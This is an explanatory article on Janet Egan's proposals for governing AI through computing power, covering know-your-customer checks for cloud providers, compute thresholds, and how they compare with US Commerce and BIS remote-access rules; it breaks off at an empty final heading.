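# Janet Egan on Compute Governance and Know-Your-Customer Rules for Cloud Providers

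## Who is Janet Egan, and why does she start from computing power?

Janet Egan is an Australian policy analyst and an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy. She studies how artificial intelligence affects national security, particularly how governments could use computing power to oversee the most capable AI systems. In her best-known proposal, from 2023, she and Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing hardware, argued that cloud companies should verify who rents very large amounts of AI computing power, much as banks verify who opens an account, and should report high-risk customers to the US government.

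### From Canberra to Washington

Before she worked on compute governance, Egan was a director in Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to Just Security's author page *Janet Egan*, her work there covered 5G security, cyber security, foreign interference, foreign investment and trade, and critical infrastructure security. She sat on the prime minister's taskforce on critical technologies. She was also the first director of policy in the Office of Supply Chain Resilience, where, according to CNAS's biography *Janet Egan*, she worked with industry and other governments to find and address weak points in supply chains. AI chips are a natural next subject for someone with that background, because only a handful of companies make them and a handful of others rent them out.

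She holds a degree in political philosophy from Monash University and a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School. She was at Harvard when she and Heim published their proposal, and she still gave that affiliation in March 2024. By January 2025, when she discussed a new US rule on chip exports with Heim on the podcast *Lawfare Daily* (2025), she was a senior fellow at CNAS. She was also deputy director of the think tank's technology programme by November 2025, when Egan, Michaels and Withers published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report on managing AI risks. On 1 December 2026, CNAS's *Technology & National Security* staff list gave her title as adjunct senior fellow, which CNAS uses for experts outside its resident staff.

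The projects Egan offers to supervise at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reflect her current interests. Her mentor page, *Janet Egan*, lists one on how much Chinese developers use AI chips through the cloud. Others concern where and why companies build data centres, and what the United States and China could agree on about AI risk.

### Compute, FLOP and the cloud

People in the field call computing power "compute", and they also use the word for the chips and data centres. Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and to run the finished model for users, which they call inference. Both jobs consist almost entirely of multiplying and adding, so people can measure them by counting the operations.

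FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a whole job, while FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them, like distance and speed. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in training. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for one another. If they reach 40 per cent of that peak, ten thousand H100s perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The same cluster would need about 290 days to reach that threshold, and one three times the size would need about 96.

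A regulator can find a chip's speed on its specification sheet. The total computation used in a training run also depends on how many chips the customer used and for how long. Anyone who knows these figures and can estimate how busy the chips were can estimate the total without seeing the customer's code. Much of Egan's approach depends on being able to make this estimate.

Most AI developers do not own the hardware they use. A data centre for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) holds tens of thousands of specialised chips and is expensive to build, so developers often rent from a cloud company. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it. Egan and her co-authors prefer the term "compute provider" to "cloud company" because it also includes firms such as Meta that mostly supply their own computing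 power.

Renting complicates export controls, the older way governments restrict access to chips. The United States requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets one. These controls apply to objects that cross a border, but a customer in a restricted country who rents the same chips in a data centre elsewhere may never import anything. Specialists call this remote access. A supplier that rents out chips can also end a customer's access at any time, whereas a chip that has been sold is very hard to get back once delivered.

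### The case for compute as a lever

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument more fully than any other publication with Egan's name on it. She was the third of eight authors and one of those who contributed most to its direction and content. The paper carries a notice that its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it, so it is safer to treat its details as the group's position than as hers alone.

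Egan and her co-authors start from a gap in enforcement. Governments were beginning to require AI companies to report what they trained, but still depended largely on what the companies chose to tell them, and companies have growing reasons to obscure the facts. A government that wants a second source of information could look at the data, algorithms, skilled people or compute that a developer needs. Data and algorithms are hard to track because they are very easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that a supplier can count and withhold. With the technology of 2024, a developer also had to put the thousands of chips for a large training run in one place, where they were difficult to hide.

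Few firms can supply compute on that scale, and each serves several AI developers, so Heim and colleagues argue that a regulator would have fewer firms to deal with. Ordinary businesses and individuals would also be excluded, because the proposal is aimed at workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Heim and colleagues compare the providers' role to that of airlines, which keep passenger records and refuse boarding in specified cases. They also compare it to that of banks, which verify identities and look for illicit flows of money on the state's behalf, although there are far more banks than large compute providers.

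The comparison with banks is weaker when the AI developer and the cloud provider are not separate parties, as a bank and its customer normally are. Several leading AI developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Google trains its models on its own chips, and OpenAI had its partnership with Microsoft. Heim and colleagues reply that a company should not escape the rules by labelling its usage internal, which closes a loophole in the definitions but does not supply an independent observer. Where developer and provider are one firm, the government must again rely on self-reporting, though it may now ask more precise questions.

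### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles, one of which is securer. In this role, providers would have to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run it. Providers already guard their buildings, patch the software built into their hardware and keep customers' work separate. Heim and colleagues judged these measures good enough against opportunistic attackers, provided that customers also invest in their own security, but too weak against persistent, well-funded experts. They suggest that governments could set legal standards, as the United States already does for data centres that hold health records or defence data. But customers control their own staff and passwords, so a duty on providers alone would leave much of the risk in place.

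Record keeping would be the easiest role to add, because providers already log usage for billing. They would have to record how much compute each legal entity used. If an AI system later caused financial loss or physical harm, investigators could trace who had built it. Under the proposal, regulators might see high-level usage figures on request, while the details would stay confidential unless an enforcement action or a court case required them.

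A verifier also checks what the customer has declared. Suppose developers must report any training run above a certain size, and one claims to be training several small models that each fall below the threshold. The provider would compare that claim with the actual pattern of use and flag any mismatch. The authors would accept spot checks for less risky work and reserve continuous monitoring for the riskiest. They liken requests from a regulator to selective tax audits. They also note that a developer could evade the check by dividing one project among several providers so that none of them sees the whole, and they propose standardising reports and combining them across providers. That would be much more complex to run than a rule requiring each company to watch its own customers.

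Enforcement is the power to refuse or restrict compute. In the simplest case, a provider would refuse to supply compute for a very large training run until the developer proved it had notified the government. It could also take milder steps, such as stopping a single workload or cutting the customer's allocation during an inquiry. Heim and colleagues separate enforcement from verification because a provider might have to act on police intelligence about a customer whose usage looked normal.

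How far this can go depends on what a provider can see without reading its customers' data. A provider knows who pays and has basic technical information about how its hardware is running. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks with heavy traffic between them, whereas the load from serving users (inference) rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues therefore thought that providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale inference, and could feasibly estimate how many operations each had used.

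The provider cannot see from outside what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. In 2024 it could shut off an account, but it could not tell whether a model on its machines was one that a regulator had banned. Egan and her co-authors hoped that "confidential computing", a technique that lets a customer prove a fact about its work without revealing the rest, would eventually fill the gap. They also left open how to stop customers from disguising one kind of workload as another. By their own assessment, the parts of the scheme that were ready for use concerned the customer's identity and the size and type of the job, so a regulator would need other information to judge whether a model is dangerous.

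### Is size a good guide to danger?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against relying on size in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models in 2024 were outperforming much larger ones from a year or two earlier because of better data and training methods. Developers could also improve a finished model with techniques that add little or nothing to its training compute. A fixed FLOP threshold would therefore miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. Hooker preferred thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

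Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a narrower use in *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the same year. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy and wanted it only as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an outsider can easily check the figure. Tests of what a model can do offer neither advantage. Models above the threshold would be examined more closely, and their developers' duties would depend on the results. This deals well with half of Hooker's complaint, since a harmless model caught by the filter would only face an examination. It does little for the other half, because a dangerous model below the threshold would not be examined.

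Progress in algorithms makes that second problem worse each year. Reproducing a given ability takes less and less compute, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. The largest developers benefit from the same progress and use the compute they save to build stronger systems. Heavy use of compute therefore remains a fair sign of who will reach a new ability first, but a poor sign of who will have it a few years later.

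Models that perform better with more computing power at the time of use pose a different problem. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have sold models that reason at length before answering and tend to do better when they reason for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that governance based on training compute thresholds would no longer work if developers put their additional compute into running models for users. He thought the consequences were less clear if they used it for inference during training.

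Ord's point counts against training thresholds more than against oversight of compute providers, who can meter inference as well as training. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one and argued that this advantage matters more as AI improves. A country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and it can put more AI workers into the economy and, if need be, the military. On this view, the total compute a country or company controls is a better measure of its power than it used to be, even if the size of one training run may now be a weaker guide to the resulting model.

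Overseeing a company's total compute requires different records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed that AI companies log all the compute they use, in hours of chip time, and publish how much goes to each purpose. In their illustration, a company that is not holding back devotes 66 per cent to research that makes models more capable, and one that is holding back devotes 20 per cent. They concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, and estimate that further measures could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. Their method must also separate capabilities research from other research, which is a finer distinction than the one between training and inference. A cloud provider could count the hours of chip time, but it would have to look inside the customer's work to know what they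 were for.

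## How would the know-your-customer scheme work, and where could it fail?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese organisation that could not buy the chips could still rent them, and American cloud companies had no duty to find out who was renting. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks to make such rentals visible and close part of this gap. In a later case, Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used export-controlled Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The public learned of it only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents, as Michelle Nie, a visiting fellow at CNAS, recounts in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026). BIS has since narrowed the gap with a rule issued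 in November 2026. The rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Why not simply ban cloud access?

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have prohibited support for the remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected American cloud and chip companies to lose business under it while China built up its own capacity or found access elsewhere.

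They also thought that renting gave Washington more control than selling, since a provider can cut off a customer but nobody can recall an exported chip. A provider can also see and cap how much computing power each customer uses, whereas a buyer can combine individually harmless chips into a powerful cluster. But once a customer has trained a model and copied the weights elsewhere, closing the account no longer helps, so a provider has to spot a worrying customer early.

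Their own remedy was narrower. A provider would need a licence to supply compute above a set threshold to any organisation on the Entity List, the BIS list of restricted foreign organisations. Other Chinese customers could go on renting, and the government would use the KYC reports to learn which of them posed a risk before it restricted more. The drawback is that a Chinese developer missing from the list could legally train a frontier model on American chips in the meantime. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) gives another reason for restraint, which is that US intelligence agencies may learn something about Chinese AI developers from their use of American clouds, though he considers the value of that intelligence an open question.

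### From the threshold to the report

The duties would begin at a set amount of computation, measured in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold near the level used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Only a handful of developers could reach that level. They cited an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, so a customer on that scale could afford the paperwork. They accepted that the scheme would miss smaller models, including some that already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and left those models to other safeguards.

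Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They could lower it if training became more efficient, or raise it if defences against AI misuse improved. Egan and Heim expected training compute to keep doubling every six to 12 months, which would multiply it by eight to 64 over three years. At that pace, a threshold fixed at its 2023 level would soon cover developers well behind the frontier, while one that rose with the frontier would exempt models far larger than GPT-4. Egan and Heim offer no formula for choosing between these approaches.

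A customer approaching the threshold would have to establish its identity. The suggested checks cover its incorporation papers, registered address, directors, senior managers, board members and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would record each person's date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number, and compare the details with official registries. The customer would explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for, and the provider would look into any subletting.

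Cloud companies would keep monitoring each customer's computing use after the contract began. They already track this use because they charge by the chip-hour, meaning one chip used for one hour. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and a customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. They expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because anyone who wants thousands of scarce chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team in advance, and most customers need either far less computing than the threshold or far more.

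Providers would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Signs of high risk would include being on the Entity List or a sanctions list, unclear funding, an order for far more compute than current leading models require, and strong links to a country of concern. A provider might infer such links from the owners' location, the directors' research posts, IP addresses or large data transfers. A director's university post is weak evidence on its own, so much would depend on how the government told providers to combine these signs. Providers would also keep records of the large amounts of compute they supplied or refused.

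Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, with help from BIS, the Treasury's financial crime unit (FinCEN) and outside researchers. The government could order a provider to cut off a customer and could fine providers that deliberately ignored the rules. It might also pay whistleblowers, because officials would otherwise struggle to notice that a provider had skipped its checks. Egan and Heim also proposed an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989. The task force sets anti-money-laundering standards that member countries write into their own laws, and it publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards.

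Other writers have since combined KYC with much stronger controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers refuse compute above a threshold to any unverified user, and that regulators be able to use the same system to pause frontier training. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a customer that passed the checks could train whatever it liked unless the government added further rules.

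### An illustration with 10,000 chips

Egan and Heim give no figure in FLOP, so the numbers below are assumptions. Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the provider counts every chip at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the peak rate of an H100. One chip-hour (3,600 seconds) then counts as 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the threshold is about 5.6 million chip-hours. A customer running 10,000 chips continuously uses 240,000 chip-hours a day and reaches the threshold in about 23 days.

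| | Chip-hours | Day | FLOP counted at peak rate | FLOP performed at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% warning | 2.8 million | 12 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 80% warning | 4.4 million | 19 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Limit | 5.6 million | 23 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ |

The last column assumes that the chips average 40 per cent of their peak rate, so the customer has performed only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the provider's count reaches the limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of the compute that each cloud customer receives, includes utilisation in its formula. Under that formula, the same customer could run the chips for about 58 days before reaching the limit. A rule would therefore have to specify the method of counting, which here changes the amount of compute allowed by a factor of 2.5. Counting at the peak rate is cruder, but the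 provider needs only the bill and the chip's specification.

The chip-hours also include trial runs and other development work. Egan and Heim note that these can bring a project's total compute to between two and four times that of the training run itself.

Suppose the customer divides the 23-day job equally among three providers. Each bills about 1.9 million chip-hours, which is a third of the limit and below the 50 per cent warning. Counting at the peak rate gives some protection against bigger jobs. A project that actually performs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation needs 13.9 million chip-hours. Split among three providers, that is 4.6 million each, which triggers the 80 per cent warning but stays under the limit. Split among six, it is 2.3 million each, which triggers no warning.

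### Lessons from the banks

Banks have dealt with this trick for decades. American banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers spread their money over several accounts or days, which is called structuring. Congress eventually made structuring itself a crime.

Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and banks' compliance was low. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports from banks rose sharply, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim conclude that a compute regulator should show early on that it will impose serious penalties. For a company the size of Amazon or Microsoft, those penalties would have to be far larger than $500,000. The episode is good evidence that penalties increase reporting, but it doesn't show how much crime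 the reports prevent.

Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on it in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They expected a much lighter burden on compute providers, because the scheme would affect few customers and the providers are large companies. They don't estimate the cost, but their expectation is plausible if only a handful of developers can reach the threshold. The cost would rise as more customers crossed it. Tan is less optimistic about remote-access controls in general. He cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that hardware exports alone were already stretching BIS. Providers would then have to do most of the vetting, and the expense might lead foreign data centres to choose Chinese chips instead.

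### Hidden owners and divided jobs

A restricted organisation could rent compute through a shell company that conceals the people behind it. Egan and Heim hoped that a federal rule due to start in January 2024 would make this harder by requiring companies registered in the United States to disclose their beneficial owners. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed much of the help they had expected. They also argued that so few customers need this much compute that a government team could investigate them individually and make spot checks. That proposal holds up better, particularly since, as Tan points out, a customer can also disguise its location with a virtual private network, which makes its IP address unreliable evidence of where it is.

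Structuring is a harder problem. Egan and Heim would rely on the fraud checks that each provider probably already uses to spot one customer posing as several. But when a customer divides the work among competing providers, those providers have to compare records, and antitrust law may restrict what they can share. Egan and Heim wanted official guidance on this, or protection written into law. They were somewhat encouraged by a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats.

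They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. It would work well against a developer that used its own name with every provider. But if the developer used a different shell company with each one, the lists would share no entries, so the providers would first have to identify the true owners.

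In 2023 the scheme also had some technical protection, because developers wanted all their chips in one closely connected cluster. That protection has weakened, because separate clusters can now train on different parts of the data and exchange updates less often, which makes it easier to spread a run over several clouds. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes these methods and found that work on KYC and monitoring was not advancing fast enough to keep up with them.

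Providers could look for signs of a divided run in their customers' activity. Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that structuring is detectable, but *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that their argument assumes each provider can recognise training on its own chips. A customer might disguise training as inference or as work unrelated to AI. Physics limits this disguise, because the step in which a model learns from its errors takes about twice as many operations as the step that produces an answer, and so uses more energy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found no systematic tests of how well classifiers that detect training withstand deliberate evasion.

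### What about privacy?

A provider can identify a customer without knowing what the customer is doing. Some providers sell a form of confidential computing that makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Egan and Heim reply that the scheme does not require access to that data, because billing records are enough to measure the compute. They admit that the customer's stated purpose is difficult to verify.

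Some critics object to the identity checks themselves. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, considered KYC for the cloud incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). Nie answers the related charge of surveillance by comparing providers with banks, which verify customers and flag suspicious activity without, in her view, putting everyone's finances under surveillance. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR protect individuals and put fewer limits on data about companies. That is a fair answer for records of a company's compute use, but it does not cover owners' birth dates and home addresses, which are personal data even when the customer is a company.

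### Chips beyond the provider's reach

A company that trains on its own chips has no outside provider to check it. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for such companies to monitor themselves and keep records, but they left the details to further research and expected the government would need new legal authority.

Power meters might provide an independent check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating pattern that training produces in a data centre's electricity use. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. Of the eight disguises they tried, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step worked. It hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs.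 The method has not yet been shown to work on a real data centre's power supply, and detecting a run is easier than working out its size.

Providers abroad are a more immediate problem. Tan reports that in December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent arranged a $1.2 billion deal to rent 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips from a cloud company in Japan. Even at the rate assumed in the illustration, which is slow for a B200, those chips would reach the limit in about 15 days. A KYC duty on American providers would not apply to that deal. Egan and Heim foresaw that the United States, acting alone, could drive customers to countries with looser rules. They wanted it to try diplomacy first with countries that have many data centres, and to threaten to withhold American chips only if that failed. Tan expects host countries to object anyway, because the checks would cost them revenue and extend American authority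 over infrastructure on their soil.

In another of Tan's cases, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tan thinks that is enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Yet at the illustration's rate, those chips would reach the threshold in about 100 days, so leaving it near GPT-4's level would now subject a fairly small developer to the full checks.

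### Training and inference on the same bill

Egan and Heim's proposal covers only the development of AI models and leaves inference for later work, but a count of chip-hours does not distinguish the two. A company serving a chatbot on 10,000 chips would reach the illustration's limit in 23 days without training anything. Egan and Heim also do not set a period over which the hours add up. Without one, even a customer with 1,000 chips would reach the limit in about 230 days.

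If a regulator exempted inference, customers would have a reason to disguise training as inference. Covering both would bring in more ordinary businesses, but it would also account for models that become more capable when they use more compute to answer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* considers whether providers could watch for unusual bursts of inference, such as those from someone using AI to search for weaknesses in software, and doubts that such use would stand out from legitimate work. KYC would not make it easier to detect, but investigators could use KYC records to find out who had rented the chips.

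## How do the US government's cloud rules compare with her proposal?

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for chips that serve Chinese companies through foreign data centres. Unlike either measure, Egan and Heim's scheme would also cover American customers, including the companies that build frontier AI.

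### Checks on foreign customers

The US government first took up KYC for the cloud because foreign hackers were renting American servers, often through resellers and under false names, and using them to attack American targets from American IP addresses. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required Commerce to write rules making IaaS providers verify the identities of foreigners who opened accounts. Commerce would also be able to restrict accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries. The order did not deal with AI training.

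President Biden added AI to the cloud rules in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Heim and Egan (2023) summarise the order's cloud provisions in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. Commerce had until 28 January 2024 to propose rules requiring American providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce changed the definition, this meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to identify their customers.

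Commerce combined the two orders in one proposal, published on 29 January 2024. It would have required every American IaaS provider to run a written programme for identifying foreign customers, and to make its foreign resellers do the same. The provider would have collected each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses, along with details of beneficial owners, and certified its programme to Commerce every year. The proposal set no minimum amount of compute, so a foreigner renting one small server would have gone through the same checks as one renting 10,000 AI chips. Only the reports on AI training depended on what the customer was building, and they would have been due within 15 days.

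Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that the definition of IaaS was too broad, that the checks were too costly, and that foreign customers would move to providers elsewhere. They also doubted that the checks would stop hackers, who can use stolen identities. These objections apply less to Egan and Heim's scheme, which would exempt nearly all accounts. Someone using a stolen identity may be able to rent a server briefly, but is unlikely to go undetected while negotiating for a cluster that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

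Commerce had not finalised the proposal when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require the AI reports but left in place the 2021 order, which is the basis for the identity checks. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

The dates give little reason to think that Egan and Heim's paper shaped these measures. The 2021 order came more than two years before the paper, Biden's order came out in the same month, and the 2024 proposal carried out instructions already in the two orders.

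### What Heim and Egan told BIS

Heim and Egan submitted their scheme to the government in a different consultation. In October 2023 BIS tightened its controls on AI chips with a rule called *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* and invited comments on several questions, the first of which concerned customers who develop AI through an IaaS provider. Heim and Egan answered that question on 15 December 2023, in their own names rather than their organisations'. Their comment came six weeks before the customer identification proposal, so it is not evidence of what Egan thought of that proposal.

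Heim and Egan repeated their argument that rented compute is easier to control than exported chips, because a provider can measure each customer's use and cut it off at any time. They added that a provider can keep verifying who its customer is, whereas an export licence controls only where a chip is first sent.

They supported 10²⁶ operations as the initial threshold, well above the GPT-4 level they had suggested in their paper. That threshold would exempt every existing model but cover the next generation. By their estimate, a training run of that size would need about 48,000 H100s for 60 days, which would cost at least $350 million to rent. They also asked Commerce to extend the reports beyond models with cyber capabilities, since a model might be dangerous in other ways.

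The comment suggests monitoring customers below the threshold by having providers tell Commerce every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region of the world. A sharp rise in small Chinese orders might mean that developers were splitting up large projects, or that they were sending minor jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. Reporting would take little extra work because providers already hold the figures. But regional totals are coarse, and a Chinese company renting through a subsidiary in Singapore could be counted as Singaporean demand unless the provider looked up the parent.

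Heim and Egan opposed a ban on all Chinese customers "at this stage". They reasoned that American developers would probably be the first to reach the next generation of models and discover its dangers. Biden's order required those developers to report their safety tests, so officials would have warning and could then quickly cut off more customers. The argument became weaker when Trump revoked the order, including its reporting requirement. A quick cut-off also requires providers to know who owns each account, so the government would need the KYC scheme in place before an emergency.

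They also warned that American cloud companies might respond to unilateral rules by transferring their overseas data centres to foreign owners. A KYC duty on American providers would then not cover those data centres. BIS's later rule is harder to avoid this way because it is tied to the chips.

### Licences for the chips

Until November 2026, BIS did not treat renting out a chip as exporting it. It took that position in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). However, in guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) explained that buying advanced chips had required a licence since November 2023 for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was located. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed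 a licence to buy the chips but could rent them from a Malaysian firm without one.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS attached the licence requirement to the chips, as Morrison Foerster explain, and did not declare that renting is an export. Anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to re-exports and transfers within a country. Compute is significant when it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules.

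The rule counts data centres together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading its chips over several such buildings. The rule also covers a change of use. An operator that bought chips for local customers needs a licence before it provides more than the limit to Chinese ones. The rule still applies if a foreign manufacturer has built the American chips into its own servers.

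Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". That penalty would hurt a growing company that needs new chips every year, but BIS cannot switch off chips that are already installed. In this respect, the licence is weaker than the measure Heim and Egan recommended, in which the provider cuts off the customer.

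BIS also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers unusually likely to be transit points for chips going elsewhere. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports exemptions there for companies with American headquarters, if monthly reports are filed, and for recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Heim and Egan noted in a 2023 footnote that Singapore accounted for a surprising 15 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly revenue.

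### 760 chips or ten months

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). The limit of 12 million therefore equals about 760 H100s, or only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which are a little over twice as fast.

Egan and Heim's threshold counts the total computation a customer has used, whereas the BIS limit applies to the computing capacity a customer has at one time. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 760 chips would take about ten months to reach the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP assumed in the earlier illustration, and more than four years to reach 10²⁶.

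If a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s abroad for one week, it has 13 times the capacity BIS allows without a licence but uses only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the illustration's threshold. If another company rents 750 H100s for two years, it never exceeds the BIS limit but uses 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the threshold.

A capacity limit is much easier to apply than a threshold in FLOP. The operator can calculate the TPP from the order before the customer has run anything, without knowing how busy the chips will be, over what period to add up the hours, or whether the customer is training a model or serving one to users.

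The BIS limit also applies to far smaller customers. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech used in Indonesia come to about 83 million TPP if counted as B200s, seven times the limit. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan come to about 540 million, or 45 times the limit. Both arrangements would now need a licence, even if neither data centre belongs to an American company. A limit this low makes more sense as a cap on the total computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad, including for running models they have already trained. It makes little sense as a test for frontier models, because developers train those on tens of thousands of chips.

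Structuring is still possible, since a customer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and stay under the limit at every one. Together, the 7,500 chips would perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month at their peak rate. If the customer's own software joined the clusters into one training run, BIS might regard them as linked, but the individual providers would have no obvious way of knowing. Heim and Egan suggested that providers compare their near-threshold customers to detect this, but the accounts of the new rule describe no equivalent.

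### Who has to know what?

| | Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) | Commerce proposal (2024) | BIS rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | American compute providers | American IaaS providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips, including foreign operators |
| Which customers count | Any customer near the threshold | Foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
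| What triggers the duty | Total computation near GPT-4's level | Opening an account; for AI reports, training a large model with cyber uses | More than 12 million TPP of capacity |
| What the provider must learn | Identity, owners, directors and general purpose | Identity, contact and payment details, beneficial owners | Location of headquarters and parent; direct and indirect ownership or control |
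| What the government receives | Reports on high-risk customers | Annual certifications and reports on AI training | Licence applications |
| Are American frontier developers visible? | Yes, if they rent | No | No |

The BIS rule contains a form of KYC, because an operator has to find out who its customers are to tell whether it needs a licence. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories "to perform robust due diligence on their customers", according to a passage quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Shell companies are as much of a problem here as in Egan and Heim's scheme. An operator relying on the exemption for recommendation systems would also need some idea of what its customer was running.

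The government would learn less from this licensing rule than from the reports Egan and Heim proposed. It finds out about a Chinese customer when someone applies for a licence, so it mainly learns about customers whose suppliers obey the rule. It learns nothing about American developers or about suspicious customers from countries without an embargo. Biden's order had separately required American developers to report their own large training runs, and Heim and Egan treated that requirement and the cloud reports as parts of one system. With the order revoked, the federal rules on cloud compute serve to keep chips from foreign rivals but do not help officials oversee frontier AI at home, which was half the purpose of the 2023 scheme.

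### The dispute over the rule

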